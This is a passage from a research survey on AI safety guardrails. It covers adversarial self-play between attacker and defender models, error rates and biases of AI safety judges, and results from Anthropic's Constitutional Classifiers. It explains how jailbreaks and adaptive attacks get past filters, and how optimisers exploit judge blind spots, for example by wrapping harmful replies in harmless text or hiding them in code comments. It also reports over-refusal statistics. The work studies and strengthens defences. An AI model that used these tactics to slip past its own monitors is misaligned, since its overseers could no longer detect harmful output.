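This run shows that a general-purpose agent can restore refusals quickly and cheaply. A single run doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and Skye and Eam don't report testing the retrained model against jailbreaks. It is also unclear how much the agent's judgement contributed. Lu and colleagues, without using an agent, got two models to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts by training them on 1,000 ready-made refusals, though wrongful refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%. The agent's run had a lower rate of wrongful refusals, 7.2%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because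 the models, questions and graders all differ. Training the abliterated Gemma once on a similar ready-made set, and scoring it on the same holdout questions, would show whether the agent's 12 hours of searching were worthwhile.

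## Experiments that train attackers and safety filters against each other

In most of the experiments above, the optimiser worked with test questions that people had chosen before the search began. Real attackers change their requests when a guardrail blocks them, so some researchers replace the fixed questions with a second AI model, the attacker, which looks for requests the guardrail misses. A judge picks out the attacks that worked, the researchers retrain the guardrail on them, and the attacker then trains against the improved guardrail. The guardrail is a separate safety filter in some of these experiments and the protected model's own tendency to refuse in others.

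### The contest as a game

The developer wants the guardrail whose worst case is least bad:

min over *g* of max over *a* of [*A*(*g*, *a*) + *λF*(*g*)]

Here *g* is a guardrail, *a* is a way of attacking it, *A* is the attack success rate and *F* is the false-positive rate. One percentage point of false positives counts as much as *λ* points of attack success, and a lower score is better. With *λ* = 2, a guardrail that lets through 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests scores 12. That is better than a guardrail that lets through 5% and wrongly blocks 4%, which scores 13.

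*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker influence both terms. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, and it wins if the protected model refuses them. This rewards the model for distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones instead of refusing anything that looks suspicious.

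Their game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Gibberish is a bad reply to any request, so the attacker can win by provoking it, even though gibberish is useless to a real attacker. In Paulus and colleagues' version, the attacker is rewarded only when the defending model helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

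### What an equilibrium guarantees

A game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of their game, the model replies safely to every prompt. If some prompt obtained a harmful reply, the attacker could get its best possible score by sending that prompt every time. The model could then do better by refusing everything, which counts as safe, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

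The guarantee has three limits. "Safe" means that the judge labels the reply safe, so the guarantee doesn't rule out unsafe replies that the judge misses. A model that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem's conclusion. Finally, as Liu and colleagues point out, the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

Retraining a filter on the latest attacks can miss the equilibrium, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers can tune a filter for either role-play attacks or translated attacks. The kind it is tuned for succeeds 10% of the time, and the other kind succeeds 60% of the time. If the developers always retrain on the latest attacks, the attacker switches to the other kind after every round, and its success rate returns to 60%. The equilibrium is to pick one of the two tunings at random for each request, with equal probability, which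 limits either kind of attack to a 35% success rate.

In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that their procedure converges with a suitably chosen setting. Their proof assumes that each side can adopt any probability distribution and responds perfectly to the other, whereas real models learn imperfectly from samples. Their game also penalises the attacker for moving far from its original behaviour. A real attacker faces no such penalty, so even a model at equilibrium might not withstand one. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the model responds as well as possible to every prompt. They call an exact solution generally intractable for language models and approximate it by training the two sides in turn.

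### Three rounds of attack and repair

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) built both the attacker and the protected model from Llama-3-8B, a small open model without safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 starting points and the protected model answered each prompt five times, giving 125,000 exchanges. Llama Guard 2, a public safety filter, judged the exchanges. The researchers then trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had drawn harmful replies, and the protected model to prefer its safe replies over its harmful ones.

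On a fixed test of about 2,000 prompts, attack success fell from 62.2% to 7.0% over three rounds. Diao and colleagues also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the protected model:

| Attacker | Original model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
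| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Every attacker did worse against the final model than against the original, so the retraining worked against the kinds of attack it covered. But the newest attacker still succeeded against the newest model 74% of the time, a higher rate than at the start of the experiment. A developer who saw only the fixed test results would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

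Part of the 74% could come from the judge counting refusals as successful attacks. The judge reads the prompt together with the reply, and it may flag an alarming prompt even when the model refuses, as probably happened in Abdulkadir's study. Training would then reward the attacker for writing such prompts. However, the same attacker scored only 17.7% against Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B, and that score would almost certainly have been higher if the judge were flagging the prompts alone. The attacker wasn't trained against Meta's model, so the low score doesn't show that the model would withstand an attacker that was.

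The protected model's gains did not come from refusing more often. Its wrongful refusals stayed about the same on XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and fell on 300 harmless prompts that experts had written in the style of attacks. Meta's model wrongly refused many of these prompts.

### Training a separate filter

The DuoGuard system of Deng and colleagues trains a filter rather than the model it protects. The filter has 0.5 billion parameters, and its opponent is an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training. The opponent writes eight new versions of each of about two million labelled examples in four languages. The researchers add the versions that the filter misclassifies to the training data and retrain the filter from scratch.

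The DuoGuard paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Averaged over six English benchmarks, DuoGuard scored 74.9, against 63.4 for the much larger LlamaGuard3-8B. On XSTest, the benchmark that focuses most on false alarms, DuoGuard scored 82.3 and LlamaGuard3-8B scored 88.4. Developers can't work out the false-positive rate from an F1 score alone, so they couldn't tell from these results how many legitimate requests the filter would block.

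The comparison with LlamaGuard is also a poor measure of the contest's effect, since DuoGuard had its own large set of starting examples. A better comparison is with the same filter before the first round. The clearest gains over that earlier version were in Spanish and German, which made up less than 10% of the original data but 59% of the first round's new examples. Translating more examples into those languages might have produced much of this improvement.

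In *Peer Pressure* (2026), placing a trained filter in front of an unchanged model cut attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%. *WARD* (2026) repeatedly retrains a filter for web-browsing agents on the attacks that get past it. Its filters caught nearly all attacks on four outside benchmarks that differed substantially from the training data. These benchmarks test generalisation better than SEAS's fixed test does, although their attacks were not adapted to the filters.

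### Whether the attacker needs to keep learning

Training an attacker alongside the defender is only worthwhile if it beats training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Three studies made this comparison and tested the resulting models on WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones in the same style. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam system, a single Qwen2.5-14B model played both attacker and defender. Wen and colleagues' MAGIC system and the study by Paulus and colleagues used separate attackers against Qwen2.5-7B.

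| | Training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None | 74.2% | 0.8% |
| | Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| | Learning attacker | 37.2% | 3.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | None | 70.1% | 0.8% |
| | Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 8.4% |
| | Learning attacker | 19.8% | 3.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | None | 69.6% | 0.0% |
| | Fixed attacker | 16.6% | – |
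| | Learning attacker | 8.5% | 5.6% |

All three kinds of joint training greatly reduced attack success, but the benefit of a learning attacker is less clear. In Self-RedTeam it stopped more attacks but caused more wrongful refusals, while in MAGIC it stopped fewer attacks but caused fewer wrongful refusals. Either result may still be worthwhile. In Self-RedTeam, for example, the result on attacks improved by 13 points while the result on refusals worsened by about two. But neither study improved both rates, so some of the difference may come from how each method balanced stopping attacks against avoiding wrongful refusals. Rows from different studies are not comparable because their judges and fixed baselines differed.

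Liu and colleagues report that self-play took 44–48% longer than training against fixed attacks, and that a typical run took two to four hours on four processors.

### Attackers that the guardrail has not met

A guardrail may learn to resist the attacker it trained against without becoming harder to attack in general. In *MAGIC*, training cut the success rate of the fixed attacks in WildGuardTest, another public benchmark, from 36.5% to 2.3%. Against the strongest of five other automated attackers, it cut the rate only from 75.0% to 54.7%. An attacker that spread its request over several turns and could try ten strategies still succeeded on 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% before training. Its success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% to 43.0%, so much of the remaining problem comes from allowing ten attempts.

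Self-RedTeam was similarly weak against a multi-turn attacker, whose success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 88% to 80%. That test used 50 harmful requests, so the difference is just four. Two single-turn attackers lost about 40% of their success against the same model.

Paulus and colleagues obtained better results. Two automated attackers that write readable prompts succeeded against their original Qwen model 45.0% and 48.8% of the time, but only 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against the trained one. A third attacker produces unreadable strings, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, and its success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. But these were standard attack programs with default settings, and a person trying to break this model could adapt them.

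*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success near zero. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) later tested defences meant to stop models leaking secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked the output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Harmful content is harder to recognise than a known secret, so an output filter for it would probably not work as well.

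Further rounds can improve resistance to unfamiliar attacks. *CHASE* (2026) measured average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, under five attacks kept out of training. The score fell from about 0.48 for the original model to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.12 after successive rounds. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested generalisation more directly by training a filter without one type of attack and then testing it on that type. For one such type, the filter caught 127 of 146 attacks. Any developer with labelled attack types could run this check before release.

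In *FORK* (2026), most of the guardrail's improvement came in the first rounds. Average attack success fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first update and to 32.7% after the second. *FORK* also reports that later attackers still improved against the current guardrail, but each gain was only 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points on 65 training tasks, or one to three tasks, which is too small to show whether the attackers were still making real progress.

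### Narrow attackers and forgotten attacks

An attacker that finds one reliable tactic tends to keep using it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against an unchanging model, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. When they trained the two together, no tactic exceeded 30%, probably because the model learned to resist each one as it became common. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) also found that the variety of attacks fluctuated at first but rose late in joint training.

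Models trained on attacks that are too similar defend less well against unfamiliar ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trained fresh copies of a model on attacks from successive phases of an attacker's training. When the attacker was not rewarded for variety, its attacks grew more alike, and the success rate of unfamiliar attacks on the resulting models rose from 20% to 25%.

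*DACE* (2026) detects this problem by sorting attacks into *n* categories and computing *H*(*p*)/log *n*, where *H* is the entropy of their distribution *p*. The ratio is 1 when the attacks spread evenly over all the categories and 0 when they all fall into one. *DACE* also rewards the attacker for variety. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) instead trains one attacker against many models that resist different attacks, so that no single trick works on all of them. According to *PISmith* (2026), OpenAI used this attacker in training GPT-5.6 and reported several times fewer failures than with the previous model on its hardest direct prompt-injection test, with no measurable loss of ability. Successive models differ in many ways, so the attacker may not account for all of the improvement.

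Researchers are still uncertain why the attacker's attempts become less varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes experiments to distinguish between several possible explanations, including the guardrail's updates, the attacker's own rewards and a flaw in how researchers measure variety.

Retraining can also make a guardrail forget how to stop earlier attacks. *DACE* measures this as the average, over a set of old attacks, of

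current success rate − earlier success rate

A clearly positive value indicates forgetting. In the *SEAS* table, the original attacker's success rate fell from 16.4% after the first round to 3.1% after the third, which gives a value of about −13 points, so there was no forgetting. Three rounds may be too few for forgetting to appear. Keeping old attacks in the training data, as DuoGuard does, is a simple precaution.

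### Invalid examples and refusal by appearance

An attacker can also win by changing the meaning of a request. If it rewrites a request for malware as a harmless programming question, the "harmful" label carried over from the original request becomes false. Keeping only the examples that the filter appears to get wrong greatly increases the share of false labels in the training data. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rewrites have a false label and the filter classifies 95% of all rewrites correctly, it makes real errors on 49 of the 980 properly labelled rewrites. It also appears to be wrong on 19 of the other 20 because it classified them correctly. False labels therefore make up 2% of the rewrites but 28% of the new training data. If the filter's accuracy improves to 99%, that share rises to about two thirds.

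DuoGuard passes labels on from the original examples in this way, though Deng and colleagues also filter the data. Paulus and colleagues have a judge check that each rewrite keeps its original intent, and they never let an unfaithful rewrite win against a faithful one. In *BARRED* (2026), several models debate whether each generated example has the right label, and experiments without this step confirmed that it was essential to data quality. Even faithful attacks can become less useful to someone seeking harmful help. In *CHASE*, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds, while the average harm score of its results fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

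Filters and models can learn to react to a request's topic or style instead of its intent. Wen and colleagues trained one model on plainly worded harmful requests, without an attacker. After training, it still answered 99.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, but the share of harmless requests it answered when they were written in the style of attacks fell from 99.2% to 49.6%. Topic can also mislead a model. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, LLM-LAT, another adversarial-training method, cut the share of XSTest questions that a Llama model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

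Joint training does not always prevent a model from refusing harmless requests. The Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained answered 69.9% of harmless requests written in the style of attacks, down from 98.8%, even though its score on XSTest improved from 84.4% to 88.0%. A developer who checked false positives only on XSTest would have missed this drop. One remedy is to pair each harmful training example with a harmless look-alike, as A3 does and as *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) does for filters.

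### A gate before each release

These failures give developers a reason to test every retrained filter before using it. In a talk listed by the security-conference organiser SecWest, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju described a loop for a filter already in use. AI agents continually invent attacks and send them to the live filter. The team verifies the attacks that get through and adds them to the training data, along with legitimate prompts that the filter wrongly blocked. It then retrains the filter but releases the new version only if two conditions hold:

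*D*(new) ≥ *D*(current) and *F*(new) ≤ *φ*

*D* is the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches, and *φ* is the false-positive budget. The talk summary gives no figures, but it mentions confident misses and wrongful refusals that had not shown up in the team's offline tests. It also says that scale is a problem, because the agents report many failures that are not real and someone has to sort them.

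Old attacks can show whether a new filter still blocks what earlier versions blocked, but the gate also needs attacks from outside the training loop to test whether the filter generalises. Frequent retraining adds another problem, because each new filter is another chance for one that exceeds the false-positive budget to pass by luck. Suppose the false-positive budget is 1%, the test contains 1,000 legitimate requests, and a new filter's true false-positive rate is 1.5%. The filter has about a 12% chance of passing. If a team tries ten such filters, each on fresh requests, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will pass. Testing each filter on 10,000 requests would make a false pass very unlikely.

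## Tests of the AI judges that supply the safety score

In almost every experiment described so far, an AI judge decided which replies were harmful. Researchers can test a judge by having people label a sample of the same replies and counting the disagreements. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 and found error rates from a few per cent to about half, depending on the judge and the replies.

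### From a reply to a number

A judge usually receives the request, the reply and written instructions. Under the simplest instructions, the judge answers with one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and the safety score is the share of replies with each label. Other judges return a grade, which a threshold converts into a label.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the safety organisation FAR.AI, ranked commercial models using three grades. GPT-5.4-mini rated each reply from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and what share of a list of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the reply passed the thresholds for all three grades, which were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 respectively. The team wrote the list for each request by collecting ten replies from a jailbroken model and extracting the important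 details.

This design prevents a judge from scoring a reply as harmful merely because it begins with "Sure, here is how", as cruder judges often did. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) measured each judge's bias as its average score minus the average human score, and found that most earlier judges overstated the success of attacks.

Grading a reply several times and averaging the results removes random variation, but judges often vary little between runs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, re-ran 11 judges on the same material. Most gave nearly identical verdicts each time, and the three least consistent changed 3% to 6% of their verdicts. A consistent judge also repeats its mistakes, so they can be found only by comparing its verdicts with an outside standard.

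That standard is normally human labels. When harmful replies are rare, raw agreement misleads in the same way as a filter's overall accuracy, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for a judge that calls everything harmless and 1 for a perfect judge. People don't reach 1 either; two annotators working for Timm and colleagues reached 0.80. Results also depend on the definition of harm. These annotators counted a reply as harmful only if it gave specific, usable guidance, while other studies count any reply that tries to comply, even if its instructions would fail.

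### How often judges are wrong

Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 600 replies. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the replies that people considered harmless but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. But the judge's overall miss rates were close for the two most vulnerable models, so the misses probably did little to distort the ranking.

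The two kinds of error were more balanced in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), where three people checked 375 labels from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge wrongly flagged 12 of 135 harmless replies and missed 19 of 240 harmful ones. These errors largely cancelled out, so the judge counted 233 successful attacks where people counted 240.

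Published error rates can be misleading. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its judge on 270 replies, but this is 26 misses divided by all 270 replies, including the harmless ones. The study's other figures imply that about 195 replies were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The judge also flagged about 13% of the harmless replies, not the reported 3.7%. Most of the misses involved subtle harms.

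AI judges do worst on replies to deliberate attacks. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and apparently found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.) Four other judges graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Their average accuracy was between 50% and 60%.

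These figures don't mean that judges guess at random in ordinary use, because every reply in the sample had already triggered one judge. The sample therefore contained few of the plain refusals that judges handle easily. The study also can't show how many harmful replies the StrongREJECT judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it had cleared. It does show that false alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slight variations of a prompt, and the judge can raise a false alarm on each one. In one comparison, Best-of-N seemed to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. An optimiser that relies on a judge prone to false alarms could improve its safety score by removing alarming words from harmless replies.

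Some judges are lenient and others harsh. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether replies respect human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies. For the most lenient judge, misses outnumbered false alarms by up to 20 to 1. ChatGPT more often flagged acceptable replies than missed violations. One judge's safety filter stopped it from grading many of the violations, so the hardest cases dropped out of its results. The choice of judge can therefore change reported results considerably. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for the same protected models.

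### Wording that changes the verdict

A judge's bias would matter more to an optimiser if it depended on how a reply is written than if it were steady. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four publicly available safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies in *Know Thy Judge*. They had a language model retell the replies as stories, and a person confirmed that the retelling did not change which replies were harmful. In a separate test, they put harmless text before and after each original reply.

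| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Missed when retold as stories | Missed with harmless text around them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each reply accounts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are a serious problem for automated tuning. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on ordinary replies, yet it missed every harmful reply that had harmless text on both sides. An optimiser could produce such replies by accident, for example by trying the instruction "begin and end every answer with general safety advice". HarmBench's judge was robust to this, but it missed 94% of harmful replies when the harmless text at the end was long enough.

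Apologies have a similar effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed judges two copies of the same reply, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology, while Command R tended to prefer the copy without it. The effect was smaller in a more realistic comparison between two models' replies, where adding apologies to one model's replies raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Neither larger judges nor those that agreed best with people were consistently more resistant.

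These judges are now old, and newer ones may resist these phrases, but the general problem remains in more recent systems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that an optimiser for contract review learned which terms its judge rewarded and added them to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding faults in contracts.

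### A blind area and random errors compared

Two judges with the same error rate can be very different to optimise against. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful replies and raise no false alarms, but one misses only replies that hide the harmful help in code comments, while the other misses replies at random.

The original system gives harmful replies to 200 of 1,000 test requests, and 20 of these replies use code comments. Both judges report about 180. An optimiser then finds an instruction that prevents 80 of the harmful replies and moves the other 120 into code comments. It might equally find one that prevents none and moves all 200.

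| System | Actual harmful replies | Counted by the judge with a blind area | Counted by the judge with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 180 | about 180 |
| 80 prevented, 120 moved | 120 | 0 | about 108 |
| None prevented, 200 moved | 200 | 0 | about 180 |

The judge with the blind area gives both new systems a perfect score. The other judge undercounts harm, but its count falls only when harm falls. In the earlier formula for a judge's errors, the detection rate *s* of the judge with the blind area drops from 0.9 to 0, even though the judge is unchanged. Its 10% miss rate was measured on a mixture of replies that the optimiser then changed.

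Repeated grading helps with only one of these judges. If its random errors are independent from one grading to the next, a majority vote over three gradings cuts the miss rate from 10% to 2.8%. Repeated grading does not help catch harmful replies in code comments.

Real judges fall between these extremes, and an optimiser can exploit even a subject in which the judge misses only some harmful replies. At the miss rates that Timm and colleagues found in biology and cybersecurity, a change that prevents ten harmful cybersecurity replies lowers the measured count by about 8.9. If it also causes 12 new harmful biology replies, these add only about 8.0. The score improves even though the system gives two more harmful replies overall, and the new ones are in biology, which may be the more dangerous subject.

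### When the judge is related to the models

The judge's blind spots matter most if the protected model tends to fail in the same places, which is more likely when the two models are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models were more likely to agree if they shared a developer or a basic design, but so were highly accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model judged another without an answer key, it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

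Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how a judge's similarity to a model affects the scores it gives that model. Their similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa but corrects for the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

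Favouritism is harder to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how different judges treated the same family. Across 9,312 judgments, each of four families received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Replies from a judge's own family were also easier for it to predict word by word, and accounting for this removed 61% of the statistical effect.

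Not every study finds favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test and therefore closer to guardrails, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards models from their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference after controlling for answer quality and difficulty. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated replies attributed to themselves as less harmful, but the effect was weak and inconsistent in ordinary question answering. The evidence for shared mistakes is stronger, though most of it comes from knowledge tests rather than safety questions.

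Shared mistakes alone can hide a failure. If neither the protected model nor the judge recognises a step in making a nerve agent, the model supplies it and the judge passes it. A related optimiser may also miss it when it checks the results for failures, and any training examples it writes may have the same gap. In the experiment where Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early Claude Opus 4.8, the optimiser and the protected model came from the same developer. In Skye and Eam's repair of Gemma, the agent and the judge were both OpenAI models. A judge from another developer would have been a useful check in both cases, though neither arrangement makes the result wrong.

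### What the remedies achieve and cost

**Judges from different developers** help less than their number suggests. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. The best single judge matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others, although a developer would need human labels to know which judge was best.

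Using judges from different model families is still better than using several from one family. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data labelling, found error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. With three judges, the formula gives 1.5 effective judges from one family and 1.8 from three. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), a panel from five families reduced favouritism but did not remove it. Using three judges of similar price instead of one triples the grading bill for every candidate in the search.

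**Human spot checks** are the most direct remedy for a blind area, as long as people read replies from the tuned system. In the example above, 12% of the replies that the judge cleared after tuning were harmful. Someone who read 50 cleared replies at random would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one harmful reply. If only 1% were harmful, a reader would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. At two minutes each, that is ten hours of work, or $1,500 at the hourly rate that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. Specialist subjects may also need specialist readers.

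Human labels can also correct a measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both kinds of judge error from a sample that people have labelled and includes that uncertainty in the final margin of error. In the notation used earlier, the corrected rate is

*h* = (*Ĥ* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Correcting for the error rates found by Timm and colleagues lowers a measured harmful-reply rate of 6% to 5%. But if the human labels date from before the tuning, the correction fails in the case where developers need it most, because it would leave the blind judge's measured rate of zero unchanged. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

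**Rubrics** improve AI judges' agreement with people in some tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six methods of grading jailbreaks, most of which used the same underlying model. The methods that divided the decision into parts agreed best with human labels. These methods require written criteria, sometimes for every test question, and often have to grade each reply several times.

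However, rubrics do not make related judges impartial. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a reply contained a comma. Some judges were still more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed reply if it was their own than if it came from an unrelated model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking eight medical answers favoured their own by 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

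Judges may also fail to follow a rubric that conflicts with their training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new definitions of safety and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when a definition differed from what they had learned. This matters, for instance, to a developer of a security tool who wants to allow code that a general-purpose judge would label harmful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes four rounds of rubric changes that did not improve a judge of code quality. Asking the judge for its explanation before the score then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was only five of 54 cases, but the change takes very little effort to try.

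**Rotating the judge** during the search should stop an optimiser from adapting to one judge's peculiarities. None of these studies tested rotation in an optimisation loop, and evidence that judges share errors suggests the benefit would be limited. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge was usually wrong too.

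Rotating judges also makes scores hard to compare, since a candidate may score higher only because its judge was more lenient. The developer therefore has to re-grade the current best guardrail each time the judge changes. Another option is to reserve a judge from another developer for grading the finalists after the search, which adds a few gradings instead of thousands.

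## Results from safety filters in commercial use

Some of a commercial filter's mistakes become known without a judge, because customers complain when it blocks ordinary questions and people who find a way past it often tell others. Commercial use also replaces the test set with real requests, including those from attackers with something to gain.

In other respects, observing a filter in use is a weaker method than an experiment. A company that improves a filter usually changes its models and other defences around the same time, and no comparable group of users keeps the old version. Counts of harmful requests omit those that nobody notices. Outsiders can rarely examine the traffic, so most of the figures below come from Anthropic, which sells the models that these filters guard.

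### From a list of rules to a filter

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how a language model helps to turn this list into a filter:

1. People write the rules.
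2. Claude writes a large number of requests and replies for every kind of content on the list.
3. The developers vary these examples by translating them and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They train one classifier to read requests and another to read replies, adding harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

Claude writes each example to fit a particular rule, so the example is already labelled and nobody has to sort conversations by hand. When a new kind of attack appears, the developers can amend the rules and generate more examples. People still choose the rules and thresholds, so the process is much less automated than the experiments in which agents ran the whole search.

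The first results, from February 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. In a two-month test of a prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype was expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the filters. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7%.

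In a public contest that followed, people tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. Four people then got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% figure came from prompts prepared in advance, whereas contestants could see each result and try again. The contest was also easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told contestants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't change the filters during the contest. In normal use, it could also have investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

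### A cheaper filter

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by dividing the work between two classifiers. In their final system, an activation probe reads every exchange at almost no cost and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, so its threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks. Combining the probe with the classifier also improves accuracy. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each was more likely to catch what the other missed.

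The table compares this system with its predecessors. A "high-risk weakness" is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
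| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two ordinary classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

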